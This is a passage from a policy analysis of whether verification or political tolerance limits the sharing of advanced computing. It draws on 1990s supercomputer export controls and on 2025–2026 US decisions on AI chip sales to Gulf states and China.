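"Misuse" can cover both helping a terrorist and building a cheaper chatbot than an American company's. Harack and colleagues define the risk broadly, as use against the interests of the sending state. Tan reports that some supporters of cloud controls openly include commercial interests. These supporters argue that Chinese companies could use American computing power to match American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and take a large share of the world market.

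Dennis and colleagues distinguish misuse from competition. They see a danger in competition because developers under pressure may skip safety tests to release products faster, but they also point out that helping more countries develop advanced AI is one of the aims of sharing. A receiver may want the chips entirely so that it can compete, even if the sender considers that competition a risk.

Verification cannot resolve this conflict, because inspectors look for forbidden uses such as a weapons project, and the agreement allows a company to train a good commercial model. Suppose the sender expects to lose 15 to competition whenever the receiver uses the chips as intended. Its expected loss from the rental at home is then 5.7 + 15 = 20.7, and better detection cannot reduce this below 15. Since *B* is only 10, the sender will always refuse.

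The tolerance claim is still true of such a sender, but it makes the refusal sound more respectable than it is. If the sender's real concern is lost market share, it should not demand inspections and location checks from the receiver, because passing them would not end the refusal. Dennis and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a powerful state restricts technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offers to ease the restriction in return for concessions. If an agreement listed prohibited uses, the receiver would at least know what it has to prove.

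### Governments that change their minds

Two governments can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. In the model, a government that values the benefit of a transfer at 25 accepts the outright sale, while one that values it at 5 refuses even the rental at home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American restrictions as a trade-off between commercial competitiveness, innovation, national security and credibility. A government cannot use a formula to decide how much weight each deserves.

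American policy on cloud access shows how quickly tolerance for misuse can change. The Biden administration took limited steps to restrict access, and the second Trump administration suspended them before they took effect. In May 2026, Tan wrote that the new administration was continuing its predecessor's restraint while promoting exports, but by November it had introduced a licence requirement. Detection had not become much worse in those six months, and providers could still close customers' accounts.

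Such changes are expensive for receivers. A five-year contract for computing power spans at least one American presidential election, so a customer who signs one is partly betting on how much misuse the next government will tolerate. A receiver that expects the rules to change may also hesitate to spend money on compliance.

The objection is correct, but it hardly counts against the claim, which already calls the limits political. A more serious problem is that the claim is hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any refusal to the sender finding the risk intolerable. To be testable, the claim has to predict something about how senders behave. If it is right, senders should accept rentals that they would refuse as sales, at least when they can detect misuse reasonably well, and a change of government should sometimes reverse a decision even though the available checks have stayed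 the same. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a sender that refused a transfer only because it could not check where the chips were or how they were used, and agreed as soon as it could.

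## Supercomputer sales before the AI era

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States had to decide whether to sell supercomputers to countries it only partly trusted. The machines could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons, so the US government attached conditions to the sales and later sent inspectors to check some of the machines. These sales are the closest precedent for selling AI chips under conditions, and give some evidence on whether verification or political tolerance limits what a state will share.

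### A weather computer for India

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. American officials feared that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons or break codes, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

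American and Indian negotiators argued about safeguards for a year before they reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. The United States reportedly wanted Americans to operate the supercomputer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and the Americans apparently gave way.

India asked to buy the X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from the American company Cray Research, but the United States refused. In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, for $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). India's government told the upper house of parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable", although the two models had identical processors, and that the smaller one met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). Prime Minister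 Rajiv Gandhi sounded less satisfied in a letter to President Reagan, in which he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987).

Guards could have watched two processors in one room as easily as one, so the United States presumably refused the larger machine because it could do more harm, not because it was harder to check. This choice fits the claim that a supplier's tolerance for misuse limits what it will share.

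Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that the computer remained under direct American security at the weather centre until 1994, and that the United States had barred its use for space and nuclear research. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian press reports that scientists tried and failed to get time on the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. It shows that they could stop people who asked openly, but a forecaster who slipped a weapons calculation in among the weather jobs would have been much harder to catch.

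### The second Cray and India's own machines

Cray also built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued for two years about how to keep it away from nuclear and missile work, until India gave up waiting in December 1992. The following spring, Auerbach found the computer on the floor of Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff were using its components to test replacement parts.

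By then India had its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. The government had set aside $10 million, the price of the lost Cray, to develop it. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, though far weaker than the best Crays. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

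Those figures make the Param look somewhat better than it was, because its users had to adapt their own programs to it. An engineer who had left the Param project for Cray's parent company told Martin and Raghuram that the weather centre's forecasting program gave inexact results on the Indian machine. The head of the project disputed this. In 1996 India's main nuclear laboratory was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work, though it had built its own supercomputer.

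People still disagreed about whether the delay had been a mistake. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998), a history of the controls, sets out both views. Exporters said that the U.S. government had created a competitor for Cray. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had held back India's secret weapons work, and that India had built its own machine because it could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how much time India lost. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so the controls at most postponed the tests.

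American policy towards the same institute soon changed. IBM installed a supercomputer there in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997, according to *Made in America*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, was keener on exports than its predecessor. The tolerance claim predicts this kind of reversal, but computers had also improved, so a machine of a given speed was less special in 1994 than in 1990.

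The US administration was divided in late 1992 over selling a $2 million Cray supercomputer to China's weather service. The State and Commerce departments supported the sale and the Pentagon opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992).

### Country tiers and the 1998 defence act

Johnston thinks the early controls worked until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were large, few companies made them, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly acquire or run one in secret.

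As computers spread, the United States adopted more general export rules. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and other close partners, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included South America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the licence threshold was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

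Exporters decided for themselves whether a tier 3 customer was civilian, and some made serious mistakes. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, according to Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*. Silicon Graphics, which had made four of them, said that Russian officials had said they were for environmental science, but the buyer's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

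Some diverted computers came back. A Sun Microsystems machine that had reached a Chinese military research institute through a Hong Kong distributor returned to the United States in November 1997. Russia agreed to move 16 IBM computers out of another weapons laboratory, but only after two years of negotiation. A Sun executive had put the average life of his company's products at 18 months, so recovering a computer after two years would prevent little of the harm.

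Congress reacted with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If a reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not the sale had required a licence.

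### How many computers the inspectors saw

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1999) that the Commerce Department had visited 104 of the 390 computers exported in the act's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
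| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The number of visits was less of a problem than their distribution across countries. Suppose that 20 of the 390 computers had gone to the wrong users. A random sample of 104 would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But if all 20 were in China, the single visit there had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one.

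China had refused all visits before June 1998, on grounds of sovereignty, and 105 of the unvisited computers had arrived by then. Another 82 came later but without the Chinese certificate that a visit required. The June 1998 arrangement was itself very restrictive. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, lists China's terms:

- American requests for a check were not binding.
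- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
- American diplomats could attend only if the Chinese government invited them.
- The Chinese government decided when a check took place, or whether it took place at all.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived.

A check by the buyer's own government is little more reliable than that government's word, and the time limit left buyers free to divert a machine after six months. In January 2002 a senior Commerce official told Congress that about 700 visits were outstanding, some for computers no longer advanced enough to require export controls, and that China had denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

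During a full visit, inspectors recorded the computer's serial number and location, asked who had remote access, and looked for warning signs such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial building. Johnson testified that visits, as normally conducted, could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing. Energy Department officials said a user could easily hide the real work. Examining the computer's internal data might reveal it, but this would be costly and intrusive and require specialists.

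Visits were still of some use. All 104 completed visits had favourable results, but one that was unfinished when the department reported to Congress revealed that a distributor had apparently resold two computers to a military user.

The United States could not verify what happened to almost any of the computers it sold to China, yet between February 1998 and March 1999 it let 442 of 503 proposed sales there go ahead without a licence. Tolerance seems to have decided whether the sales went ahead, as the tolerance claim says, but the other half of the claim fits poorly because the transfers were hardly verifiable.

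A supercomputer sale to a secret military site in Israel supports the same conclusion. American officials first refused the sale because they could not verify how the computer would be used. They allowed it after the threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. The site was apparently no easier to inspect than before.

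### Why the thresholds kept rising

In 1992 a computer needed an export licence if it exceeded 195 MTOPS. Ten years later the limit for tier 3 was nearly a thousand times higher.

| Announced | Licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

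In his 1999 report to Congress, the president accepted that the computers newly freed from export controls had important military uses. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and nuclear blast simulations ran on machines of 10,000 to 21,000. But he argued that the computers were becoming too widely available to control. In the earlier model's terms, officials thought that *s*, the share of harm a buyer could do with other suppliers' products, had risen close to 1.

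US officials should have had stronger evidence for their export limits on computers. They based the limits on the processors that manufacturers expected to mass-produce, not on actual sales. The August 2000 limit was just above the 26,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) of an eight-processor computer expected to be common in early 2001. The 2002 limit matched a 32-processor server built on Intel's new Itanium chip. The General Accounting Office later surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a server, according to IT World Canada.

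Clusters were a more serious problem for the controls. A buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, from readily available parts. It calls the control system "ineffective". One Indian organisation advertised its own cluster design while on the American list of buyers suspected of weapons work. Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that clusters were harder to run than to build, so buyers still needed skilled staff.

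The 1998 act stayed in force after it had lost much of its purpose. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing its requirements. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the speed at which the act had originally required an inspector's visit.

### What carries over to AI chips

The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a supercomputer sale to an Israeli university network, where experts could hardly have told air-flow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile. AI chips are also dual-use, and even inspectors with full access to a data centre's records would often have similar trouble telling civilian work from military work.

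The United States sold India a slower machine, with conditions, much as Nvidia later designed the weaker H20 for China. The United States could guard one Cray in one building for several years, but it could not guard every foreign data centre with American chips.

Inspectors still need the receiving state's consent, and a government could set the same terms for AI data centres that China set in 1998. Timed signals can now locate a machine without a visit, but neither signals nor visits show what the machine is doing. A government that kept inspectors out could also forbid its companies to let their chips respond to the signals.

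The numbers are far larger now, with a few million advanced AI chips compared with 390 computers a year. The increase matters more for smuggling than for inspections. Inspectors can find thousands of chips in one data centre. But a server fits in a crate, and it can run without the prolonged help from its manufacturer that early supercomputers needed.

Concentrated supply is probably the sender's biggest advantage over the 1990s. Buyers could get around the old limits by building clusters from ordinary processors, which the United States generally did not control and which companies expected to produce by the tens of thousands a month. AI data centres are also clusters, but their chips need licences themselves. That advantage will shrink as consumer graphics chips and Chinese AI chips improve. If American officials come under pressure to raise the limits again, they should check what rival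 suppliers have actually sold instead of relying on manufacturers' forecasts as their predecessors did.

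## American decisions on AI chip sales since 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a limit on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration never applied it. Instead, it approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and later reopened sales to China. The technology for checking on chips improved only a little in those two years, so something other than verification probably caused any large change in how much a country could buy.

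### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* lists 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle group of all other countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists 18 low-risk destinations, including the United States.

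Companies from the low-risk group could buy chips almost freely, but they had to promise in writing not to pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models, without American permission. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other embargoed countries.

The middle group included friendly states such as Poland. Each country in it could import 790 million TPP of advanced chips in total from 2025 to 2027, which comes to

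790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.

A country could get more chips than its cap allowed in two ways. If its government gave the United States suitable security assurances, BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent, to nearly 100,000 H100s. Data-centre operators could also apply for approval in advance. Operators from low-risk countries could get approval to build in most of the world, while those from the middle group needed approval for each country. Both had to meet security standards and report regularly to BIS.

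Operators from the middle group also had to be able to verify that their chips stayed in the approved country, and BIS named signal-delay checks as one possible method. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls this the most concrete recent case of BIS making access depend on verification.

Small orders were the weak point, as Burga warned. Each company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and no national limit applied to these imports. Thirty companies could therefore have imported more in one year than the national cap allowed in three.

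### Why the rule never took effect

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries.

Many of those countries had complained. So had the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which argued that the limits could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that 120 nations had learned they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for dozens of countries. Hogan Lovells lists only ten of the European Union's 27 members as low-risk destinations. Mondaq reports that some American AI companies, which it does not name,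 supported the rule.

These critics objected to the cost and the insult, and none is on record saying that better inspections would have satisfied them.

BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in its November 2026 rule on remote access, commenting that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. Nobody therefore found out whether operators would have met the security standards, or how many governments would have offered assurances in return for a higher cap.

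Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that kept the idea of more checks for larger orders. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes three levels:

- Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval.
- Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have to disclose their business activities and accept on-site inspections by American officials.
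- An organisation putting 200,000 or more chips in one country would also need assurances from its government, and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The department withdrew the draft in March. An American official told Reuters that it was only an early version, while Tom's Hardware suspects that officials disagreed about it. The draft would have required the largest buyers to invest in American data centres as well as provide evidence, but such investment does not show how a foreign data centre uses its chips.

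### Sales to the Gulf states

Until 2025, the United States blocked large chip sales to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would reach China. President Trump visited the region the same week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. Nvidia announced plans to supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first batch would be 18,000 Blackwell processors, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

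Later that year the United States authorised each country to buy up to 35,000 chips, as The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports. If all of them were B300s, at about 54,000 TPP each, the total for one country would be

35,000 × 54,000 ≈ 1.9 billion TPP.

That is more than twice the Diffusion Rule's national cap, and more than a country could have reached by giving government assurances. Approved data-centre operators might have imported more under the old rule, but only after meeting its security standards.

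The licences reportedly required the buyer's country to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home. Tom's Hardware calculates that applying this condition to other markets would have roughly doubled the cost of a foreign data centre.

Humain expanded its plans in October 2026 to include about 27,000 more chips. About 6,000 are B300s, which it expected to start installing before the end of the year. The rest are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and still depend on final agreements. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts. The US government may accept an American customer more readily than a foreign one, but The National does not report whether this helped the deal.

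Qatar received a much larger approval on 23 November 2026, for 300,000 advanced chips. Up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest will go to QAI, a Qatari state company. The United States keeps legal authority over the owners of up to two-thirds of the chips, although the chips will be on territory that the Qatari government controls.

### G42 and the licence-free list

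G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had spent years trying to win the US government's trust. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports that in 2024 G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Microsoft holds a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. When Microsoft invested, the two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security and responsible use. G42 handles controlled chips under its own system, called the Regulated Technology Environment.

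In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries that includes the United States' closest export-control partners. UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can now import advanced AI chips without a licence, as can eight American companies building data centres there, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and no buyer may supply the chips to prohibited users or for prohibited uses.

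BIS explains its decision in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal. It credits the UAE with a key role in the American military operation against Iran and mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praises the country's export controls and says a BIS officer posted there works with local authorities to prevent diversion. Other Emirati companies can apply for the same treatment, and BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record".

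The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. BIS has not explained what becoming American involves. It could mean registering in an American state, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026).

EnterpriseAM gives three possible motives for the expiry date. Washington may want an easy way out if it finds that technology is leaking to China, something to trade in wider negotiations with the UAE, or a share in a valuable company, like the one it took in Intel. The date would serve all three, so the rule's text doesn't show which matters most. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects the ambiguity to last as long as the United States "sees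 commercial interest without evidence of risk".

American ownership would improve security somewhat by putting the chips' operator under American law. A court could then demand records, and officials could order the company to drop a customer, though ownership would not show where the chips are. But G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data and computing beyond the reach of foreign law, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, says American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer. G42 has nevertheless held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report.

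Little is publicly known about whether G42 has kept its promises. The company says it will continue to comply fully with all applicable requirements, and BIS describes close cooperation with the Emirati authorities, but neither says how many chips have been counted or sites inspected. No independent audit of G42's system seems to be public. More was known publicly about supercomputers in 1998, when auditors told Congress that officials had visited 11 of the 20 machines sold to the UAE.

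Some critics see a conflict of interest in the decisions on chip sales to the United Arab Emirates. CoinGape reports scrutiny of financial ties between World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business linked to President Trump, and companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. The timing is grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that these ties influenced a licence.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. He had recently met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors.

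BIS turned the announcement into a licensing policy in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who met these conditions:

1. **Supply.** The exporter certifies that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
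2. **Volume.** Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
3. **Testing.** An independent American laboratory checks a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described.
4. **Customers.** The buyer screens its own customers and protects the site. The exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

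A separate presidential order put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff, before they can go to China.

Only the condition on customers is mainly about misuse, and it leaves much of the checking to the buyer. The laboratory test in America can confirm that an H200 is no faster than it should be, but not how the chip will be used in China. The volume limit depends on American demand. If Nvidia ships 800,000 H200s for use in America, it can send 400,000 to China, and the limit is the same whether the buyers are internet companies or fronts for the army. BIS promises to check the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate".

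Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. BIS also said the conditions should keep China's computing power from exceeding America's. Both arguments are mostly about competition, and neither depends on knowing how a particular buyer uses its chips.

Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. Measured in total processing performance (TPP), that is about eight times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland.

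The screening of buyers also drew criticism. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, New York Times reporters visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, in an industrial park near Beijing and found an empty building. The park's managers had no record of the company. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front.

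If they are right, the reviewers either missed something a single visit would have revealed or knew about it and approved the sale anyway. The approval alone does not show which. The newspaper also found dozens of other approved companies with questionable links.

### How few chips arrived

On 14 July 2026, six months after the new policy began, Kessler told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). According to Quaggin (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

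China's own import restrictions were a large part of the reason. In August Beijing began issuing import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which could not power them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out. The roughly 600,000 chips said to be waiting there in November would need 420 megawatts at 700 watts each, not counting cooling.

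Reuters' sources may have overestimated the number of chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $25,000 a chip, the price Burga uses for an H100, this would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips. In August, Nvidia had described its Chinese data-centre revenue as near zero. If the sources were right, most of the chips in Hong Kong had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales figures.

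For most of 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips in November, the US government was willing to allow more H200 sales to China than the Chinese government would let in, so American policy was not the main limit on sales.

The Trump administration refused to allow sales to China of any chip better than the H200. Nvidia also asked for permission to export Blackwell chips, but the administration never gave it, according to The Straits Times. By then the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

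### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Under existing law, the Commerce Department can allow or block chip exports without asking Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require the department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences for China. Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, the same month as the H200 policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

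Congress would find this power hard to use. The president can veto a joint resolution, and would usually have reason to, since his own administration would have issued the licence. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The notice period might still matter, because officials would have to name a buyer like New Matrix to sceptical legislators before the chips were shipped.

Republican Senator Jim Banks added his version to the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks's version is meant to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The White House contributed to the remote-access provisions but had not endorsed the bill by mid-November,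 according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Trump opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change little immediately. It would mainly affect later decisions, because neither he nor his successor could drop the restriction as easily as BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. It is unclear whether the 30-day notice is still in the final text.

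The former congressman who wrote in Townhall that Congress was repeating its mistake with satellites also opposes this bill. He argues that foreign sales pay for American research, and that customers who invest in a competitor's system are hard to win back. His argument is more convincing for Gulf buyers, who had few good alternatives and chose American chips, than for China, whose government was already holding back American chips that Washington had approved.

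In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove an earlier measure, Banks's Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for AI chips. A few weeks later, BIS adopted a weaker form of that priority in its conditions on supply.

The politics had changed by December 2026, after Democrats won control of Congress and the Megaspeed affair damaged Nvidia's reputation. The final defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act as well as the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet passed it in early December.

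### Verification or bargaining

| Decision | Quantity | Main checks | Other terms or benefits for the United States | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, middle group | About 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with government assurances | Security standards and location checks for approved operators | None of this kind | Never enforced, then rescinded |
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025; no licence for named buyers from July 2026 | Export controls, a BIS officer, buyers' compliance records | Matching investment, military help, possible American ownership | Exemption for G42 runs to April 2027 |
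| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | Little made public | Matching investment | Humain plans about 27,000 more |
| China (H200) | Over 400,000 for three companies | Sample tests, customer screening | 25 per cent tariff | Few delivered by July; Nvidia stopped shipping in November |

Verification had some influence. The Diffusion Rule offered more chips to countries and operators that gave better assurances, which suggests that part of the American government wanted to trade chips for assurances. G42 changed its equipment and its investors before it won its exemption. BIS also kept the licence requirement for Emirati companies it had not approved, so good relations with the UAE did not exempt every buyer there.

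The evidence better supports bargaining than improved inspection as the explanation for these decisions. The administration replaced the system with the most detailed checks with individual deals, and the public record shows no new method of inspection that would explain the change. In the earlier model of tolerable risk, the matching investments and the tariff raise the benefit of a sale to the United States but do not make misuse less likely or change the chance of detecting it.

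The difference between American limits on Poland and on China is especially hard to explain by how easily each country's use of the chips could be verified. Poland is an American ally, and inspectors could probably have visited its data centres easily. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have been limited to about 50,000 H100s unless its government gave assurances. A year later, three companies in China could buy eight times as many, with weaker checks on how they were used. China had once let American officials see only one of 191 supercomputers.

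Bargaining doesn't explain everything either. Nvidia had the same lobbyists and more profit to gain from selling Blackwell chips to China, but the administration still refused to allow it. The most likely explanation is that officials thought an older chip would add less to what China could already do with domestic or smuggled ones. An inspector could not confirm that judgement about risk.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027, and what BIS does then should be the next useful evidence of how much verification matters. If BIS renews the exemption because the companies can account for their chips and customers, verification will have widened what the United States permits. If it renews the exemption only in return for shares or investment, or lets it lapse despite a clean record, the companies' compliance will have mattered much less than the terms of the deal.

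## Proposals for sharing chips by international agreement

The Gulf states and China got access to American chips through separate deals with Washington, on terms that the next administration could change. Several researchers have instead proposed international agreements that would set out in advance what a state must do to get chips and what happens if it breaks its promises. Most of these proposals draw on arrangements for civilian nuclear energy, under which states that promise not to build bombs can get help with reactors.

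### The nuclear bargain

The model goes back to 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes those uses and ensures, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA accounting and inspection of their nuclear material, known as safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

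Article IV does not entitle a state to any particular reactor, so suppliers still set their own terms. The American terms are in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. As Kerr and Nikitin explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), a report from Congress's research service, a partner without nuclear weapons normally has to accept nine conditions, including these:

- IAEA safeguards on the supplied material and equipment never expire.
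- The partner uses nothing it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
- It needs American consent to pass material on, enrich it or reprocess it. (Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for bombs.)
- The United States can demand everything back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* describes a broader right of return that also covers violations of a safeguards agreement. A Section 123 agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. Each export still needs its own licence, so the United States can reconsider whenever a partner needs fuel.

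By 2024, 178 of the 193 UN members belonged to the IAEA (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though many more could probably have built them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because alliances and cost also discouraged states from building them.

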